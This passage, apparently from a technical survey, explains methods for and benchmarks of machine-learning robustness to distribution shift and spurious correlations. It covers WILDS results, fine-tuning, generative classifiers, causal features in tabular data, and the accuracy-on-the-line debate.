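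The trials covered three kinds of method. The first kind, which includes CORAL and DANN, trains the network to represent labelled and unlabelled data with similar features. DANN does this by training a second network to tell the two sets apart from their features and penalizing the main network when the second one succeeds.

Self-training uses the model's own predictions as labels. In Noisy Student, a teacher network trains to convergence on the labelled data and then labels the unlabelled data. A student network trains on both sets, with strong random alterations to the images. The student can then become the next teacher. FixMatch instead generates new labels in every batch from the start of training, when the predictions are still poor.

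Self-supervised pretraining first trains a network without labels. One such method, SwAV, alters each image in two ways and trains the network to assign both versions to the same cluster. Ordinary training on the labelled images follows.

All the methods in the table except the first also use data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by changing their colours. FMoW scores are for the worst region.

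| Method | Camelyon17, ID | Camelyon17, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 85.8% | 70.8% | 59.3% | 33.7% |
| ERM | 90.6% | 82.0% | 60.6% | 34.8% |
| CORAL | 90.4% | 77.9% | 58.9% | 34.1% |
| DANN | 86.9% | 68.4% | 57.9% | 34.6% |
| FixMatch | 91.3% | 71.0% | 58.6% | 32.1% |
| Noisy Student | 93.2% | 86.7% | 61.3% | 37.8% |
| SwAV | 92.3% | 91.4% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
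| ERM with the missing labels | – | – | 65.4% | 58.7% |

On Camelyon17, augmentation alone raised OOD accuracy by 11.2 points without data from the new hospital. Random colour changes imitate differences in staining, so in this case someone who knew what varied between hospitals could build that knowledge into training. SwAV added another 9.4 points and reduced the gap between ID and OOD accuracy to 0.9 points, while ID accuracy also rose. The result does not show whether SwAV removed a spurious correlation or made the new stain familiar to the model.

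Performance improved much less on FMoW. Noisy Student gained three points over ERM, but training with the true labels of the same images gained almost 24. The later satellite images therefore contain a lot of useful information that these methods could not extract without labels.

On the other six datasets, no method clearly beat ERM. For iWildCam, the unlabelled photographs came from 3,215 additional cameras, none of them test cameras. CORAL reduced the gap in macro F1 from 14.8 points to 12.6, but it did so by lowering both scores, ID from 47.0 to 40.5 and OOD from 32.2 to 27.9. On CivilComments, even true labels for about 1.5 million additional comments raised worst-group accuracy only from 66.6% to 69.4%, because more data with the same mix of groups does little for the rare ones.

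Sagawa and colleagues checked their implementations on a standard benchmark that shifts from photographs to sketches. Every method except CORAL beat ERM there, but this success did not carry over to most of the WILDS datasets.

### Pretraining and careful fine-tuning

SwAV's success came from pretraining on images from the task itself. Pretraining on broad collections is more common but has not been enough by itself. Many of the models in this trial started from ImageNet weights or versions of the language model BERT and still lost accuracy on new domains. Sagawa and colleagues suggest combining broad pretraining with unlabelled data from the task.

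Fine-tuning can also destroy some of what a model learned in pretraining, as happened to CLIP and BioCLIP 2 in the wildlife studies.

A small linear example shows one way this can happen. Suppose pretraining has produced the feature z = b1·x1 + b2·x2, with b1 = b2 = 1, and the correct prediction is 2z. The training images vary only in x1, and images from the new environment vary only in x2. The model predicts v·z, where v is the weight of a new last layer and starts at 0.

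Linear probing trains v alone and reaches v = 2, which is correct in both environments. Full fine-tuning changes v and b1 together, but b2 stays at 1 because x2 is always 0 in training. With very small steps, v² − b1² keeps its initial value of −1, so training ends at b1 ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The predictions are perfect on the training images because 1.60 × 1.25 = 2, but in the new environment the model predicts 1.25·x2 instead of 2·x2 because the last layer has adapted to a feature that changed only for the training images.

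One precaution is to start with linear probing and fine-tune the whole network afterwards. In the example, the error is already zero after probing, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Another is weight interpolation, which mixes the weights θ_0 from before fine-tuning with the weights θ_1 from after it:

θ = (1 − α) θ_0 + α θ_1

An equal mix of the probed and fully fine-tuned models predicts 1.62·x2 in the new environment, which is closer to the correct value. In training, it predicts 2.11·x1 instead of 2·x1, a small loss in accuracy. Choosing α also raises again the question of which validation data to use.

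Both precautions protect the pretrained features, but neither stops the last layer from using a spurious one. In the scanner example, a linear probe would rely on the mark, because the mark predicts the label better at the training hospital. Deep feature reweighting avoids this only because it fits the last layer on data with balanced groups.

### Generative classifiers

The generative classifiers of Li and colleagues learn p(x | y), the probability of the whole input given the label, instead of p(y | x). To classify an input, they apply Bayes' rule:

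predicted label = argmax_y p(x | y) p(y)

For images, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify an image x, they add random noise ε of a random strength t, which gives

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls as the noise gets stronger. The model then estimates the noise once for each possible label. The researchers repeat this with several noise samples and choose the label with the smallest average squared error, ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖², where ε_θ is the model's estimate. If the model removes noise from a satellite image most accurately when told that it shows an airport, the prediction is "airport".

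For text, they used a language model that predicts each word piece from the preceding ones. Every training text begins with a marker for its label. At test time, the model reads the text once with each marker, and the label that makes the text most probable wins:

log p(x | y) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y)

Li and colleagues trained all the models from scratch, including the ordinary ones, so that differences in pretraining could not affect the comparison. They chose settings by class-balanced accuracy on ID data and used no group labels. In the table, OOD accuracy means worst-group accuracy for CivilComments, CelebA and Waterbirds, and worst-region accuracy for FMoW.

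| Dataset | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | Generative, ID | Generative, OOD | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% | −9.4 points |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% | +3.4 points |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% | −18.9 points |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% | −20.1 points |
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | −39.2 points |

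OOD accuracy rose on all five datasets, but for different reasons. On FMoW, the generative classifier was more accurate than ERM both ID and OOD, though its gap between the two was wider. On CivilComments, more than half of the reduction in the gap came from a 10.8-point drop in ID accuracy. A website that switched to this classifier would protect its worst-served group better but misjudge about one additional comment in every nine overall.

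Li and colleagues also plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for many models of each kind. On CelebA and CivilComments, the generative classifiers had higher OOD accuracy than ordinary ones with the same ID accuracy. Camelyon17 may show the same pattern, but its results are noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers followed the same trend as the ordinary ones but were further along it.

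The generative classifier's advantage is smaller against other remedies. In the same trial, JTT reached 31.8% on FMoW, and training on balanced classes reached 58.1% on CivilComments and 68.9% on CelebA. Training from scratch also lowers the scores of the ordinary classifiers. In the trial by Sagawa and colleagues, a pretrained language model with balanced classes scored 89.8% on average and 66.6% on the worst group of CivilComments, both higher than the generative classifier's scores. On FMoW, ERM with pretraining and augmentation reached 34.8%, only a point below the generative classifier. The generative classifier's most impressive result is on Camelyon17, where it scored 90.8% without any images from the test hospital, nearly equal to SwAV's 91.4%.

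Several checks support the explanation that modelling the whole input keeps the training gradient from fading. On CivilComments, an ordinary classifier's gradient on the majority examples quickly faded, while the generative classifier's stayed about the same size for majority and minority examples. Learning to model text was not enough by itself. A network that learned p(x) and p(y | x) together reached 35.4% on the worst group, compared with 35.7% for p(y | x) alone and 61.4% for p(x | y). Model size did not explain the generative classifiers' advantage either. The generative image model has 395 million parameters and the standard ordinary network has 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better. The generative text model is smaller than the ordinary one in the main comparison.

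### When a generative classifier ignores the shortcut

Li and colleagues studied a simple case to find out when this approach works. The core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, plus noise of variance σ². The spurious feature is B times the label in 90% of examples and −B times the label in the rest. Many other features are pure noise. The generative method is linear discriminant analysis, which models the classes as Gaussian distributions that share a covariance matrix.

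With unlimited data, this method weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. The core feature gets a weight of 2/σ². The spurious feature has class means of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so it gets a weight of 1.6/(0.36B), or about 4.4 if B = 1.

With σ = 0.15, the core weight is 89, and the spurious feature hardly affects the prediction. With σ = 0.6, the core weight is only 5.6, and the classifier gets 99.9% of the examples right when both features point to the correct label, but only 63% when the spurious feature points to the wrong one. In the simulations, the generative method nearly ignored the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples at σ = 0.15, while logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution.

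A generative classifier thus gives the most weight to whichever feature is most consistent within each class, which in the scanner example is the mark. Even with a perfect model of p(x | y), Bayes' rule would give the same log-odds, 1.39c + 2.94m, so the classifier would make the same mistakes at a new hospital.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make predictions, which Li and colleagues call impractically large. The diffusion model has to run several times for each possible label, and FMoW has 62 labels.

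### Causal features in tabular data

Tables of patient or census records allow a more direct test of invariance, because each column has a meaning and a developer can delete the ones that are not causes. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks with natural shifts. Like WILDS, it includes only tasks where accuracy drops. The drop for well-tuned tree-based models ranges from 1.25 points for predicting income in a new region to 34.5 points for predicting a student's next answer at a new school.

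None of the 19 methods compared, including IRM, CORAL and Group DRO, consistently beat ordinary methods. Some robustness methods reduced the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but they also lowered in-distribution accuracy.

The size of the gap was closely related to the change in label proportions, and methods designed for label shift did not remove this relationship. A change in label proportions can lower accuracy even without a spurious feature. If 80% of people in the training data repay a loan and 60% do so elsewhere, a model that always predicts repayment loses 20 percentage points of accuracy.

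*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) used 14 of these tasks and two others to test whether causes make better predictors. Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns using published research and expert advice. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They called obesity "arguably causal" because it contributes to diabetes but insulin treatment can also increase weight. They then trained standard models and remedies on each set of columns, about 42,000 models in all.

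Models that used all the columns had the highest ID and OOD accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the gap between their ID and OOD accuracy was also significantly smaller than that of models limited to causal columns. The causal models had a smaller gap only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they always predicted the majority label. They did this in seven tasks altogether, which is less surprising given that the causal model used five of the 7,491 columns in the hospital data.

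Adding columns that are effects of the outcome to the causal columns raised OOD accuracy in all five tasks that had such effects. IRM and four related methods never outperformed standard models with the arguably causal columns. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks.

### Why the causal models did worse

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined which columns' relation to the outcome had changed. In three of the tasks with the largest differences, this relation had changed most for many of the supposed causes and hardly at all for many other columns. In the income task, the unstable "causes" included birthplace and race. Either the classification was wrong or hidden variables affected both these columns and income.

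They illustrate the missing condition with a simulation in which

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a vector of non-causal ones, and s = 1 in training. If the features are independent with variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1, a model with all of them has a squared error of 1 when s stays at 1. A model with x alone has an error of 1 + ‖b‖². If s changes to −1, the second error is the same, but the first rises to 1 + 4‖b‖². Limiting the model to x therefore pays only if the other relations change enough.

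The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say their findings are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. The columns also leave out many causes, and proxies can help when causes are missing, as Zuo and Wang's example showed. Machlanski and colleagues' analysis gives a developer little guidance in advance, because seeing which relations changed requires labels from the new domain.

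Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation. If the domains differ only in how often each kind of case occurs, and those frequencies depend only on the features, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others. In the scanner example, the hospitals also have the same kinds of patient in different proportions, but the proportions depend on the mark and the label together, so the best predictor changes.

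One task, on the student data, resembles that case. It had the largest accuracy drop, and removing the column for the skill being tested raised OOD accuracy, even though the skill is as clear a cause of a right or wrong answer as any column in the study.

### Pretrained models for tables

Newer models for tables take the labelled training rows as input and predict new rows without updating any weights. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks. The models it classes as pretrained on real data had the highest average OOD AUC, about 0.79. They also had the largest average gap, 0.019, compared with 0.012 for models pretrained on synthetic data. Their OOD advantage therefore came from better performance overall. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of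 real data, because the paper places Google's TabFM in the real-data group but describes its training data as synthetic.

Adapting a tabular foundation model for robustness gives uneven results. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) raised the average worst-group accuracy of TabPFN from 66.8% to 71.1% across data from three US states, with almost no change in mean accuracy. When the training and test data came from different states, the average rose from 64.2% to 68.3%. But worst-group accuracy fell by five to six points whenever the training data came from Massachusetts, where it had been highest before adaptation.

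### Using a few labels from the new environment

A developer who can label a few examples from the new environment can use them to check which features remain stable there, instead of guessing. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) worked out how many labels this takes for linear regression. The developer uses causal knowledge to list M feature sets that may be invariant, fits one predictor for each set on the plentiful training data, and then chooses or combines the predictors using the new labels.

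Let Δ be the difference in squared error, in the new environment, between the best candidate and the next best. Up to constants, the number of new labels has to be at least

log(M) / Δ

and no method can reliably do with fewer. The result also requires enough training data and a limited change in the distribution of the features. In favourable cases, the saving is large. Learning d coefficients to within an error of ε from the new environment alone takes a number of labels proportional to d/ε, whereas choosing among good candidates takes a number proportional to d.

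Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful when the environments differ strongly. Zuo and Wang give an example of two environments that cannot be distinguished with unlabelled data. The right choice about the proxy lowers the error by 3.5 in the first environment and by 0.5 in the second. By this formula, choosing correctly in the second takes about seven times as many labels as in the first, but a wrong choice there raises the error by only a seventh as much.

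## Comparisons across many models and the dispute over what benchmarks test

Some studies compare hundreds or thousands of models on a single shift to find out whether those with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. If the shift reverses a correlation, the models that rely on it most should do best in distribution and worst out of distribution. Most of these studies have found that the two accuracies rise together. Researchers disagree about whether this is because harmful spurious correlations are rare or because the benchmarks do not test for them.

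### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line*, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each shift, they plotted every model as a point, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical one. They scaled both axes with the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The transform spreads out accuracies near 100%, which would otherwise bunch together. On this scale, the points often lie close to a straight line:

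Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

If the slope a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy has 75.8% OOD accuracy, and one with 97.7% has 91.9%. A negative slope would mean that models with higher ID accuracy do worse on the new data. The table shows how well a line fits the points, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
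| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

A close fit shows that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, but models can still lose accuracy OOD. FMoW, for example, has one of the largest drops in WILDS and also one of the straightest lines. On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, regularization, training length or number of training examples moved models only along the line.

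Miller and colleagues therefore propose using the line as a baseline for judging remedies. If a remedy raises OOD accuracy only as much as the line predicts from its ID accuracy, it has helped no more than an ordinary improvement would. They call OOD accuracy above the prediction "effective robustness".

Camelyon17 was an exception. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation but did not eliminate it, and pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relationship between in-distribution and new-hospital accuracy closer.

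### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The two labels, +1 and −1, are equally common, and the inputs are Gaussian with mean y·μ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an ID accuracy of

Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

so its probit-transformed accuracy is the fraction in brackets. The shift changes the mean to αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. The new probit-transformed accuracy is

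(α/γ) · θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖) + β θ·Δ/(γσ‖θ‖)

The first term is the old value multiplied by α/γ, which is the slope of the line. The second term is the deviation from the line. It is tiny in high dimensions because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. With 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 0.003.

The theorem depends on the shift being random with respect to what the classifiers have learned. A reversed spurious correlation is not random in this sense, because it changes a feature that the classifiers use. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A hospital that rearranges its scanners has a similar effect on a classifier that relies on the scanner mark, although it doesn't intend to. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether natural shifts reverse the correlations that models rely on, since it assumes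 that they do not.

### Reading the line as good news

Some researchers concluded from such lines that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice. In a large study of fine-tuned image models, Wenzel and others found several patterns, including cases with no clear trend, but no case where higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Mania and Sra suggested that the lines appear because many benchmarks contain only mild shifts. Miller and colleagues were more cautious and explicitly rejected the idea that researchers should work only on ID accuracy.

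Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, attributed the missing trade-offs to the choice of models. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers used a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions retrained for ten passes without this method. These had similar ID accuracy but widely varying OOD accuracy, as Wenzel and others had found.

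Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and the date-stamped research papers from Wild-Time. On these two, ID and OOD accuracy often peaked at different stages of training, so a developer who stops when ID accuracy peaks would often miss the model with the highest OOD accuracy.

### When a shift can expose reliance on a spurious feature

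Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues object to the benchmarks themselves. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not meet them. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the work, describes misspecified benchmarks as those where models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the new data.

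This idea can be written as a comparison between two predictors. Let f_all be the most accurate predictor in training that uses all the features, and f_core the most accurate one that uses only the core features. A shift exposes harmful reliance if

acc_ID(f_all) > acc_ID(f_core)  and  acc_OOD(f_all) < acc_OOD(f_core)

In the scanner example, where f_all predicts from the mark and f_core predicts from the shadow, the second inequality holds only at hospitals where the mark matches the label less than 80% of the time.

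In a simple Gaussian example, a spurious feature can lose more than half its strength before using it does harm. Suppose that, given the label y, a core and a spurious feature are independent with variance 1 and both have mean y in training. The best classifier adds them and has an in-distribution accuracy of Φ(√2), or 92.1%. If the mean of the spurious feature changes to m·y, the classifier's accuracy becomes Φ((1 + m)/√2), while the core feature alone still gives Φ(1), or 84.1%. Including the spurious feature therefore lowers accuracy only when m falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

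If a shift satisfies both inequalities, f_all has the higher ID accuracy and f_core has the higher OOD accuracy. The rising line described by accuracy on the line then cannot pass through both models' points, unless they are so close together that the difference is lost in the scatter. So if a rising line describes every possible model, the shift does not expose harmful reliance.

However, a survey covers only models that someone has trained. Suppose the spurious feature in the Gaussian example reverses completely (m = −1), and better networks extract the core feature more clearly, so its mean is k·y with a larger k.

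| Core strength k | All features, ID | All features, OOD | Core only, ID and OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 75.6% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 97.7% |

Across the networks that use all the features, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, even though each would do better on the new data without the spurious feature. The trade-off appears only when the comparison includes networks that ignore that feature. The core-only network with k = 1.5 has lower ID accuracy than the best network with all features (93.3% against 98.7%) but higher OOD accuracy (93.3% against 91.0%). A linear trend among models trained by ERM is therefore weak evidence that spurious correlations are harmless. It is also weaker evidence that a benchmark is misspecified than the theorem might suggest, because these models may differ mainly in quality and rely on nearly the same features.

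### Which benchmarks meet the condition

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined the leading datasets for testing OOD performance, including those in DomainBed and WILDS. They found that most show accuracy on the line and judged these unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They listed the few suitable datasets and recommended looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change how features relate to labels.

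A few earlier results let us check the two inequalities directly. Colored MNIST satisfies both, since ERM with colour is more accurate than the greyscale network in training and much less accurate in testing. The pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues probably do too when pneumonia is far more common at one hospital than at the other, although the drop in Indiana is uncertain. The 16 tabular tasks of Nastl and Hardt do not satisfy both, at least if the causal columns are the core features, because models with all the columns did best both in and out of distribution.

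This check requires a network known to use only core features, and none is available for most photographs and tissue slides. Researchers use the line instead, despite the weakness described above.

### OODSelect: looking inside the shifted data

A rising line for a whole dataset can also conceal a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to search for such parts. They train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and record which OOD examples each model gets right. Each example j receives a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and the method chooses the weights to minimize

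corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ (S − Σ_j s_j)²

The first term is the correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. The second keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen value S. The table gives the largest selection, among the sizes tried, for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

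| OOD data | Correlation, all examples | Largest selection | Correlation, selection | Rank correlation, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (a different photo collection) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
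| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays have an inverse relationship on more than half of the data. Better models do worse on 77% of the images but still do better overall because their gains on the other 23% are larger. For example, if accuracy falls by one point on the larger part and rises by 12 on the smaller, overall accuracy rises by about two points.

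### Could the search have created the pattern?

The researchers used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose among selections and the remaining 20% to compute the final correlations. Correlations computed on the same models that guided the search would have meant little, because a search through 71,433 X-rays for those on which good models fail is bound to find some. The pattern also held for the models that played no part in the search. For the X-rays, it persisted, though more weakly, when the models in the search and the final test came from different architecture families.

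Random selections of X-rays kept a correlation of about 0.84 at larger sizes, so taking a subset does not by itself make the correlation negative. Selecting the images that differed most from the training data, as measured by CLIP, did not produce the strong negative correlations either, so unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation. The selected X-rays had nearly the same mix of labels as the full set (39% showed no abnormality, compared with 38% overall), so the search did not find a trade-off simply by picking one of the two labels.

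Salaudeen and colleagues report that rank correlations lead to the same conclusions. This is true for the X-rays and CivilComments, but the evidence is weaker for PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17, where the rank correlation on the largest selection is positive. A few models may therefore account for the negative figure in those two cases.

Another comparison was meant to rule out difficulty alone as the explanation. The correlation was usually close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. But in the smallest of these sets it was exactly zero, as one would expect if hardly any model got any of the examples right, so the comparison is uninformative there. In some larger sets it was clearly negative, such as −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays.

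Wrong labels in the test data could produce such a pattern. If an X-ray shows a disease but is labeled "no finding", better models are more likely to detect the disease and therefore to be marked wrong. Vision-language models that had not been trained for these tasks provide evidence against this explanation. Their correlations on the selected examples were strongly positive, including 0.94 for the X-rays, although wrong labels should have penalized the better models among them too. This comparison assumes that the models are accurate enough on X-rays for their ranking to be meaningful, and their training data may have included some of the public datasets.

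Holding out models does not test whether the pattern applies to new examples, because the search and the final test use the same ones. A study could test this by selecting images from half of the patients, describing what those images have in common and checking that description on the other half. The selected X-rays differ from the full set in sex, race, support devices and certain conditions of the lining of the lung. In an illustration of the wildlife photographs, the selected examples include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the rest include well-centred bobcats in daylight. Automatically generated descriptions were inconsistent, and the tissue slides have too little accompanying information to interpret.

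Models with higher overall accuracy can be less accurate on a subset even without a distribution shift. At the training hospital in the scanner example, a model that relies more on the mark is more accurate overall but less accurate on the 5% of patients whose mark is misleading. Running OODSelect on held-out ID data would show how much of the pattern exists before any shift. The method finds something closer to low worst-group accuracy than to a shift that makes the whole population worse off. In the conference version of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation, a more careful claim than the "is often" in their first preprint.

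### Label noise and the wrong line

A falling line does not prove that a spurious correlation is the cause either. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and others show that wrong labels in the training data, together with nuisance features, can make ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions. Nuisance features are irrelevant to the label, but a large model can use them to memorize mislabeled examples, much as the overparameterized models in earlier sections used noise to memorize exceptions. The weights it gives these features do little harm while the features vary as they did in training.

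To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a linear classifier's score for the correct label is Gaussian with mean 1 and has two independent sources of error. The first is imprecision about the core features, with a standard deviation of 0.7 with a small training dataset and 0.5 with a large one. The second is the nuisance features, whose standard deviation grows from 0.05 to 0.15 because the large dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. ID accuracy rises from 92% with the small dataset to 97% with the large one. In a new environment where the nuisance features vary ten times as much, accuracy is 88% with the small dataset and 74% with the large one.

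No nuisance feature in this example was associated with the true label in training, so a developer who responded to the falling line by removing suspected spurious features would be addressing the wrong problem. Correcting the labels, or stopping training before the model memorizes the incorrect ones, would help more.

### Measuring the shift directly

Researchers can try to measure the type of shift in the data instead of inferring it from models' accuracies. If the feature that changes is known, they can calculate Ye and colleagues' measures of diversity shift (D_div) and correlation shift (D_cor) from simple counts. D_cor is 0.75 for colour in Colored MNIST, with the two training environments pooled, and 0.35 for the background in Waterbirds. D_div is zero for both because the test images contain no new colours or kinds of background.

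The changing features in natural images are unknown, so Ye and colleagues estimated the quantities from what a network had learned. They then compared remedies on two groups of datasets, each dominated by one type of shift, and found that remedies with strengths on one type had limitations on the other. An average over a mixed collection of datasets can therefore hide both a remedy's success and its failure. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also warn against averaging results across datasets, according to Stanford HAI.

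*NICO++* (2023) measures covariate shift and concept shift (a change in the label for a given input) in its own images of objects in varied surroundings and in eight other collections, including PACS, iWildCam and FMoW. It reports that its own images have the most covariate shift and the least concept shift. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), these measurements showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

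*NICO++* presents low concept shift as an advantage, which seems to conflict with the demand for benchmarks where correlations change. The conflict comes partly from how concept shift is defined. If the input is the whole photograph, high concept shift means that similar photographs have different labels in different domains, which no model could be expected to predict. But the correlation between background and label can reverse even when the correct label for each photograph stays the same. Low concept shift therefore makes a test fair but does not ensure that it contains a harmful correlation shift.

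The WhyShift study (2023) tested more than 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind. This is probably because a row in a table omits many causes of the outcome, as when Cai and colleagues withheld education from their employment data, whereas a photograph usually shows the animal to be identified. Conclusions from image benchmarks about how often such changes occur therefore do not apply to tables. But a change in P(Y | X) may also come from a missing variable or a new labelling practice, so the WhyShift result does not measure how common spurious correlations are either.

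### The case for testing natural shifts anyway

A natural shift is worth testing whatever its cause. A hospital buying a tumour detector needs to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own slides, and a drop in accuracy caused by unfamiliar staining harms patients as much as one caused by a spurious correlation. Koh and colleagues did not require the drops in WILDS to come from reversed correlations. On a shift like the one in FMoW, accuracy on the line is also useful because it lets developers choose between ordinary models without labels from the new environment.

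Using only benchmarks without accuracy on the line would introduce its own bias. These benchmarks are cases where ordinary training is known to go wrong, so a remedy could do well on them while lowering accuracy on most of the shifts that developers meet. The risk is even greater with OODSelect, which picks examples because better models fail on them. Its selections can reveal a weakness, but a model's accuracy on them does not estimate its accuracy at any real hospital.

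The criticism does succeed against a stronger claim, that a good score on these benchmarks shows robustness to spurious correlations. Suppose that 80% of X-rays with a collapsed lung also show a chest tube. A model that ignores tubes detects 70% of all cases. A model that relies on them detects 95% of the cases with a tube and 30% of those without, or 82% overall. If the new hospital has the same mix of patients, the second model is better both in and out of distribution, and the two models lie on a rising line. Yet the second model misses 70% of the patients without a tube, who have not been treated and most need the diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend developing methods that improve accuracy both on average and on such subsets, which requires benchmarks to report the two separately.
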